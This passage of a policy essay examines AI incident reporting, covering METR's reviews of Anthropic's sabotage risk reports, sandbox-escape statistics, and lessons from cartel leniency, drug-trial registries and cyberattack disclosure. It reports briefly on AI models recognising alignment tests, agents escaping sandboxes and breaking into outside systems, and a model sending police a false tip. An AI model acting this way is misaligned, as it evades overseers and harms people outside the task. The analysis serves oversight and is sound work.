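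| Period | Three months, part-time | August–October 2025 | February–March 2026 | March–May 2026 |
| Private evidence | None reported | Unredacted report, internal review, written and spoken answers, one employee interview | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Supplementary evidence, including the survey questions |
| View of the developer's conclusion | Important gaps in the case for it | Agreed | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
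| Effect on the reviewer's objections | None reported | Fell from 23 to 12 | Two significant and six minor ones removed | One significant and one minor one removed, on the expectation of corrections |

METR's agreement with Anthropic depended partly on evidence from outside the reports. METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage if Opus 4.6 hadn't been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR also wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information before agreeing.

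It is reasonable to take reassurance from a few weeks without known incidents, but only if incidents come to light quickly. Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police. METR had already advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into collecting incidents and to share them with reviewers, so that its claims of having found nothing concerning would carry more weight.

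### Did the reviews change what developers did?

The reviews changed documents. METR's list of objections to the pilot report fell from 23 to 12, and some of the 12 were new, so more than half of the original objections were gone. Not all of those led to corrections in the report, because METR withdrew some after Anthropic privately explained itself.

There is much less evidence that developers changed what they did. METR reached its conclusions after Opus 4.6 was released, so the reviews could not have influenced the decision to release it. There is no public evidence that DeepMind changed a model, a test or its oversight because of Barrett and colleagues. After METR advised against unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning, Anthropic suggested that it would take steps toward avoiding it in future models, which METR called promising.

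In 2025, METR objected that Anthropic had understated how far its alignment tests might mislead if a model could recognize them as tests. This was again METR's main disagreement in March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the use of its internal coding tool instead of 10%. Whether Anthropic followed this recommendation would be a better test of the review than any change of wording.

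Developers are not required to act on a reviewer's findings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on how developers should disclose and act on the results of external assessments, and little practical guidance on how to make assessors independent. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" public external review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

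Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's 2026 reviews. It didn't, and METR's only change during the publication check was to a minor passage that revealed too much about training. METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. Still, needing the company's permission to publish gives a reviewer some reason to soften its criticism, and METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redacting sensitive information.

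Barrett and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases at all. DeepMind received a long list of its failings because it had published a detailed argument, while companies that published nothing avoided this criticism. Barrett and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by keeping their criticism constructive, but a developer that publishes first is still at a disadvantage. A legal duty to publish would remove that disadvantage, because developers could no longer avoid criticism by staying silent.

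Short of a law, METR's procedure seems a good compromise. METR gives the developer a draft, allows time for corrections, and then publishes its reviews of both the original and revised reports. The developer gets credit for fixing its mistakes, and readers can still see what they were.

### Treating any weakened claim as an incident

Reviewers see a safety case at one moment, and later events may make it wrong. Anthropic's August 2026 report contains an example. The company uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were not running on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the discovery led Anthropic to retroactively revise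 one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk, though the rating stayed no worse than "low".

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it had no real chance to catch the gap. The gap also would not count as a critical safety incident in California unless it had led to an injury or a catastrophe. But it was plainly a defeater for any claim that the filters covered all use of the models.

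Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, arguing that it poses no unacceptable threat, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in this document. If a developer had claimed that its system couldn't meaningfully help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then found someone using it that way, it would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, whether or not the attack succeeded.

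Nuclear power already has a somewhat similar reporting system. In 2024, an American operator notified the federal regulator that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The failure harmed nobody, but it mattered because the plant's safety depended on that structure.

Ortega argues that his definition would also be easier to apply than one based on whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. An engineer on call may not know whether an attack on a water plant could become a national emergency, but can check the attack against a list of claims. The definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI had claimed that agents under test could not reach outside systems and the regime had covered testing. Ortega's proposal applies only after public release, though he notes that developers could write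 similar cases for internal use.

Feakins and colleagues find the idea of a national security safety case odd, because engineers have usually treated safety and security as separate fields with different methods. This is more of a problem for the document Ortega proposes than for the definition, which a regulator could apply to any safety case.

A more serious problem is that a developer could report less by making fewer claims. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release to make sure it includes broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But a developer can easily argue that an event didn't weaken a broad claim, and Ortega doesn't specify how strong the evidence would have to be. METR complained in March that Anthropic had never specified how much misbehavior would be incompatible with its claims about Opus 4.6. Barrett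 and colleagues recommend stating in advance what would overturn a claim, which would also make the incident definition workable.

Ortega leaves revision of the safety case to the agency's discretion. The agency could investigate an incident and then order the developer, and others with the same weakness, to amend their cases. A stricter rule would require each report to name the claim it weakens, and would bar the developer from relying on that claim until the developer had revised it. Reviewers would know at once which part of the argument to re-examine, but developers would have a reason not to file reports, because a report could halt their work.

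### What unreported incidents do to the numbers

Some claims in a safety case are numerical, and for these it is possible to calculate how much an incident should change them. Suppose a developer claims that its agents escape the sandbox in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, because it has recorded no escapes in 3,000 runs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean record would be:

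***(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05***

A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

If there have been some escapes, the bound is the escape rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. One escape in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and five raise it to about 3.5 in 1,000. A single escape therefore defeats the developer's claim. If the developer changed nothing and kept counting, it would need about 1,700 more runs without an escape to return the bound to 1 in 1,000. If it rebuilt the sandbox, it would need 3,000 new runs without an escape, unless it could argue that the old runs were still evidence about the new design.

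Suppose that five escapes occur but the developer reports only one. The regulator then calculates a risk bound of 1.6 for the safety case, less than half the 3.5 that the full record supports. If each escape independently has a one-in-five chance of being reported to the regulator, there is a 33% chance that the regulator hears of none of the five and accepts the original claim.

A regulator that knew the reporting rate could correct for it. If only a fifth of escapes lead to a report, the regulator should multiply the bound by five:

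| Escapes reported in 3,000 runs | Bound if the developer reports every escape | Bound if it reports one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 per 1,000 | 5.0 per 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 per 1,000 | 7.9 per 1,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 per 1,000 | 17.5 per 1,000 |

The corrected bound for one report is 7.9. This is higher than the 3.5 that five known escapes would support, because a regulator who has seen one report can't rule out eight or ten escapes. With reporting this poor, the developer would need a clean record over 15,000 runs, instead of 3,000, to support its original claim. An honest developer could therefore avoid much of that testing by showing that it catches and reports nearly every escape, for instance by letting outsiders check a random sample of its logs.

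These calculations assume that the runs are independent and representative of how the developer will use the system. Neither assumption is safe for AI. If 3,000 runs share 30 sandbox configurations, and an escape depends entirely on whether the configuration has a gap, the developer has run only 30 independent tests. A record with no escapes would then show only that fewer than about one configuration in ten has a gap. Runs from last spring may also be weak evidence about a more capable model in the autumn, and simple test tasks may give an agent no reason to leave the sandbox.

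Incident counts can also refute a strong safety claim much more easily than they can support one. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take about three billion failure-free runs, but a single reported escape early on would refute the claim.

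## Does reporting survive when secrecy pays?

Price-fixing cartels, drug trials and cyberattacks on listed companies give companies a strong reason to hide bad news. In all three fields, some companies report anyway, mostly because they expect someone else to reveal the secret or because they need something from the regulator. Without either pressure, reporting is patchy, and the worst cyberattacks seem the most likely to stay hidden. AI developers have similar reasons for secrecy, but few of the proposed remedies have supporting evidence.

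### The race to confess

Companies in a cartel agree to keep prices high, and each profits as long as the agreement stays secret. The US Justice Department began offering leniency to cartel members in 1978, strengthened the offer in 1993 and added a policy for individuals in 1994 (Hammond and Barnett, 2008, *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program*). Only the first company to confess can avoid prosecution under the program. The European Commission started its own program in 1996 and in 2002 made full immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation.

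Suppose two companies fix prices, and each would pay a $100 million fine if caught. The authority has a 10% chance of catching them unaided, so silence has an expected cost of $10 million. A company that confesses first pays no fine but loses $30 million in profits and customers' lawsuits. If each company trusts the other, both stay silent. But if one company thinks there is a chance *q* that its partner will confess first, the expected cost of silence, in millions of dollars, becomes:

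***100q + 10(1 − q)***

This exceeds $30 million once *q* is above about 22%. The partner can make the same calculation, so a little distrust in one company creates more in the other. If only one company knows the secret, it has no partner who could reveal it, so *q* is zero and immunity gives it no reason to confess.

A laboratory experiment summarized by Competition Policy International supports this account. When the first to report received immunity, high fines deterred cartels even if the authority could not have found them by itself, because members feared betrayal. However, Connor and Miller (2018), in *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines*, found that actual American fines closely followed the economic harm a cartel caused but did not vary with the chance of detection, although theory recommends that they should.

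Nobody can count hidden cartels, so researchers infer the effect of leniency from the ones that are discovered. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, reasoned that if leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. He tested this on 20 years of American indictments and similar charges, and the results were consistent with better detection and better deterrence. A later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better.

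Other studies are less clear. Levenstein and Suslow examined more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that stronger leniency had no significant effect on whether cartels broke up, although it was associated with fewer new ones. Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, used the 12-year gap between the EU's adoption of leniency and Spain's. In the short run, detected cartels had lasted about twice as long as those detected before leniency, because the policy exposed old and stable ones. In the long run, they had lasted roughly half as long. Borrell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what happened to undetected cartels.

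Companies also confess more slowly than the word "race" suggests. Gärtner and Zhou's *Delays in Leniency Application* (2012) found that, in European cases, more than three-quarters of first applicants came forward only after their cartel had collapsed. Nearly 40% waited at least a year after the collapse, and more than half applied after the Commission had raided companies' offices. Immunity remained available until another member confessed or the Commission found the cartel, so a company could wait if it thought nobody else would talk.

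Automatic immunity seems to have helped. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, reports that a member had confessed before the investigation in only 24% of detected cartels before the 2002 reform, and that this share nearly tripled afterwards. An AI regulator could copy this by stating in advance exactly what a developer gains by reporting, and could discourage waiting by setting a deadline. It would also have to avoid being too generous because, as Spagnolo and Marvão note in *Cartels and Leniency*, an authority can use generous leniency to win many convictions while weakening deterrence.

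### When companies had to publish failed trials

A company that publishes a failed drug trial may lose sales and show competitors which approach to avoid. Even so, a 2007 American law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, requires sponsors to post summary results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the duty covers certain trials of regulated drugs and devices but not observational studies or the earliest drug trials. Sponsors normally have 12 months to post results after they finish collecting data on the trial's main outcome.

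Reporting improved greatly for trials used to win approval of a product. In *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, which examined drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions, sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials not subject to the law and all 41 that were. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found that reporting rose from 15% to 84% for high-risk heart devices. Neither study had a separate comparison group, and medical journals had also begun to demand registration, so the law may not explain all of the improvement. These sponsors also had little chance of hiding the trials from the FDA, which approves drugs and devices, because they had used the trials to support their applications.

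Across all the trials covered by the law, the record was much worse. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported about 41% on time and about 64% at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, even though they had more to gain from secrecy. This suggests that much of the failure came from neglect, and that a company with a compliance department may report reliably even when it dislikes the results.

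Because enforcement was weak, sponsors risked little by failing to report. The FDA could fine them more than $10,000 a day but had fined nobody by the time DeVito and colleagues published their findings. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect.

Even a poorly enforced duty may be better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that the universities had posted results for only about 10% of the trials due by the study's standard, leaving 1,468 without results. The register's compliance tracker counted only four of the 1,468 as subject to the American law, although a court ruling that year had extended the law to older trials. Some of these universities may have published results elsewhere, so the gap between 10% and 64% probably overstates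 the effect of a legal duty.

### The cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Listed companies must tell investors about cyberattacks that do material damage, but outsiders can seldom detect these attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, identified some of the attacks that companies had hidden. They classified an attack as withheld if the company kept quiet for at least two days after learning of it and an outsider then revealed it.

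Their 276 attacks took place between 2010 and 2015:

| Type of case | Number | Average change in share price over the following month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack before outsiders did, or at the same time | 143 | −0.72% |
| The company withheld the attack and an outsider revealed it | 47 | −3.56% |
| An outsider revealed the attack and the company called it immaterial | 86 | +0.95% |

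Share prices, adjusted for movements in the wider market, fell more after withheld attacks than after disclosed ones, which suggests that companies hid the more damaging attacks. Withheld attacks also scored slightly higher on a separate index of severity, based on the number and type of records stolen.

Amir and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of what investors infer from silence. If investors think a silent company may be hiding an attack, its silence already lowers its share price somewhat. A manager therefore gains by disclosing an attack only if disclosure would lower the price less than silence does.

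They estimate where managers draw the line. Disclosed attacks lowered share prices by 0.72% on average. If the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the manager's cutoff, the cutoff is twice the average, or 1.44%. Withheld attacks cost 3.56% on average, so silence lowers the price by 1.44% when investors see this chance of a hidden attack:

***1.44 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 40%***

At that level of suspicion, a manager would reveal an attack that would cost 1% and hide one that would cost 5%. More suspicion would make disclosing the second attack more attractive too.

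The study can't show how many attacks companies hid, because its sample leaves out those that nobody revealed. Outsiders may also be more likely to notice a large breach than a small one, which would make the withheld attacks in the sample worse than withheld attacks in general. Investors' anger at the concealment probably explains part of the larger fall in share prices, although Amir and colleagues found similar results after trying to separate that reaction from the damage the attacks did.

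Companies that disclosed had an average of about 14 financial analysts following them, compared with 10 for those that withheld, and had reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. Clear legal duties also seem to matter. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack where state law clearly required the company to report it than where disclosure depended more on their judgment. California's AI law leaves a similar judgment to the developer, who has to decide whether a model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

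### Why AI developers keep quiet

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes several ways to reduce the drawbacks of reporting for developers, and other fields have tried related measures. The table matches these measures with the main motives for secrecy.

| What the developer fears | Possible remedy | Evidence that the remedy increases reporting |
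|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn its methods | Tiered disclosure; exemption from public-records laws | Indirect: confidential schemes in aviation attract many reports, but they differ in other ways too |
| Plaintiffs use the report in court | Limits on use as evidence | Little: environmental laws that protected only audit documents had no detectable effect |
| Investors sell, or a public offering suffers | A clear duty that leaves little to managers' judgment | Some, from cyberattacks on listed companies |
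| The release of a model is delayed | Delayed publication; a refundable bond | Some for delayed publication, from drug trials; none for a bond |
| Attackers or hostile states learn from the report | Restricted circulation within government; delayed publication | None measured |

A useful incident report can reveal a lot about how a system works. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a full description of an AI agent may include its code, permissions, tools, memory and the messages it exchanged. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose sending different information to different readers. Government would see details of how a company trains and uses its models, while other developers and independent experts would see only the risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any.

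A developer can report a failure that has little to do with the model, such as a DNS gap, without mentioning the model's training data. Reporting is much harder when the training method caused the problem because, as Kolt and colleagues concede, a technique for making a model safe can also be part of what makes it commercially valuable. Exempting reports from public-records laws keeps competitors from obtaining them through records requests, but it does not stop a careless official from leaking them.

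Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want that information. An AI law could keep the report out of court, as the federal cyber reporting law does.

Such a rule would remove only part of the fear. Amir and colleagues note that lawsuits follow almost every data breach, whether the company disclosed it or someone else did. Protecting the report wouldn't stop these lawsuits, which a company can avoid only if the breach stays secret. A report may also expose a company to several authorities at once. FREE Policy Briefs recommends that companies in corruption cases have a single point where they can report different offenses and receive leniency for all of them. AI developers would need something similar, since a promise from California doesn't bind a federal agency or the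 European Commission.

Anthropic filed papers for a public offering in October 2026, as Hoefer's article notes. A developer about to sell shares could lose far more from investors' reaction to an incident than from any fine. A company worth $500 billion would lose $17.8 billion in value if it suffered the average fall for a withheld cyberattack, compared with $3.6 billion for a disclosed one. These averages come from ordinary companies and may not fit AI developers, but even a much smaller loss would far exceed California's $1 million fine.

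Confidential reporting can't remove this motive, because a company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about material problems. It may therefore be tempted to postpone an investigation in the weeks before an offering. Once the company is listed, though, analysts will follow it and investors can sue over misleading statements. If AI developers behave like the companies Amir and colleagues studied, that scrutiny should increase disclosure.

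A developer may accept that an incident will become public eventually but want to release its model first. Drug companies have a similar concern, and the law lets a company seeking a product's first approval postpone posting trial results until shortly after the decision. Sponsors posted results for 32 of the 41 psychiatric and neurological trials within 30 days of approval. But the FDA already had those results when it decided. An AI regulator should likewise receive the report immediately and allow a delay only in publication.

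Delaying publication won't reassure a developer that expects the regulator to stop the release. Kolt and colleagues suggest a bond, which each developer would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in installments as long as it took part in good faith. They intend it mainly to assure developers that their rivals will also participate, but it could discourage concealment too. If a delay would cost $50 million and a concealed incident has a 10% chance of coming out, the developer would have to risk losing more than $500 million for concealment to be the more expensive choice on average. A fine of that size would have the same effect, but the scheme already holds the bond, so it could work without a law or a long court case. However, someone would have to judge good faith, and a small developer might struggle to raise the deposit. Nobody appears to have tested such a bond for AI.

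**National security.** A report on how a model wrote malware could help someone repeat it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* also warns that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Kolt and colleagues would let developers send the most dangerous details only to agencies able to protect and understand them. A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 offers a precedent for delay. Listed companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, but they may delay if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Any delay for AI should expire unless an official renews it, because the developer and the government may both prefer to keep an embarrassing failure secret.

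### Could AI have its own race to confess?

Two AI developers rarely know about the same incident. When an agent escapes from one company's sandbox, that company's competitors usually don't find out, so they can't report it first. Even if two developers bought the same faulty test environment, each would know only about its own escapes. Offering immunity to the first developer to report would therefore create little of the distrust that breaks up cartels.

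An investigation of one developer might still prompt others to come forward. Zhou found that a raid on one cartel increased confessions in other markets where one of its members also colluded. Of 176 leniency applications from such overlapping cartels, 78 came within six months of a raid in another market. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The dates alone don't establish that one disclosure caused the other, and the companies, unlike cartel members, had no shared secret to reveal. But other developers can learn from a public incident what to look for, and it can lead them to expect questions.

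A race is more plausible between a developer, its staff and its outside evaluators, who may all know about the same incident. Suppose that each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of telling the authority within a year. The chance that at least one of them tells is about 10% if five people know and about 33% if 20 do. In the earlier example of a developer with $5 million to lose by reporting, confession became cheaper once the chance of exposure passed about 24%, so it would be the cheaper choice if 20 people knew but not if only five did.

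To use this, a regulator could reduce the company's penalty only if the company reports before an employee or evaluator does. Each party would need a different incentive:

- An engineer who switched off required monitoring might want immunity for herself, as individuals can get under American cartel policy.
- A colleague who did nothing wrong would need protection from dismissal, and perhaps a reward.
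- An evaluator has no penalty to escape, so it would need a legal duty to report serious findings.

The main weakness is that a developer can control who knows about a failure. Every member of a cartel knows the cartel exists, but a developer can withhold certain logs from evaluators or limit an investigation to three trusted people. Such secrecy would also make the system less safe, because fewer engineers would learn from the failure. A law could guarantee evaluators access to randomly chosen logs and void any contract term that stops staff from talking to the authority.

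Managers might also discourage internal reports if an employee could make the company lose its leniency by contacting the authority an hour after making one. A short grace period, such as 72 hours after the first internal report, would give an honest company time to come forward. The cartel studies suggest such a race could work, but they don't test it where one party employs or pays the others.

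### What the public would not hear

When reports stay confidential, people other than the developer bear the harm. Before the American trial law applied, 29 of the trials used in approving psychiatric and neurological drugs had disappointing results. Sponsors left 10 of these unpublished and published seven with a misleading interpretation. The FDA had access to the results, but doctors who relied on journals did not get an accurate account of most of the disappointing trials. An AI regulator could similarly know about repeated escapes while customers kept buying the product and legislators saw no reason to act. Hoefer also says that standards bodies, insurers and courts would benefit from a record of real incidents.

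The usual reply is that the authority can publish a summary and withhold the sensitive details. The drug trials give this some support, though the sample is very small. Of the six disappointing trials that the law covered, all were published and only one had a misleading interpretation.

Someone also has to check the summaries. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined late-stage trials in leading medical journals and found that 74% had at least one discrepancy between the article and the results on the register. Some may have been trivial, but a reader with only one version would not have known about them. For AI incidents, the authority should write the summary from the full confidential report, or at least compare the two before publication.

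A useful summary would give more detail than anonymized annual totals like California's. It would include the developer's name, when the incident happened, which type of safeguard failed, whether the incident affected anyone outside the company, and whether an outsider has confirmed the repair. It could leave out the training method and the exact route of the escape.

A summary of this kind would protect a developer's know-how but not its reputation. Investors and customers would react to news that an agent had broken into another company, even if they never learned how. Critics of confidentiality want to preserve that outside pressure, but it also gives the developer a reason to hide the incident. Tiered disclosure can't remove that reason, so the authority would still need logs, evaluators and protected employees to find out what the developer left out.
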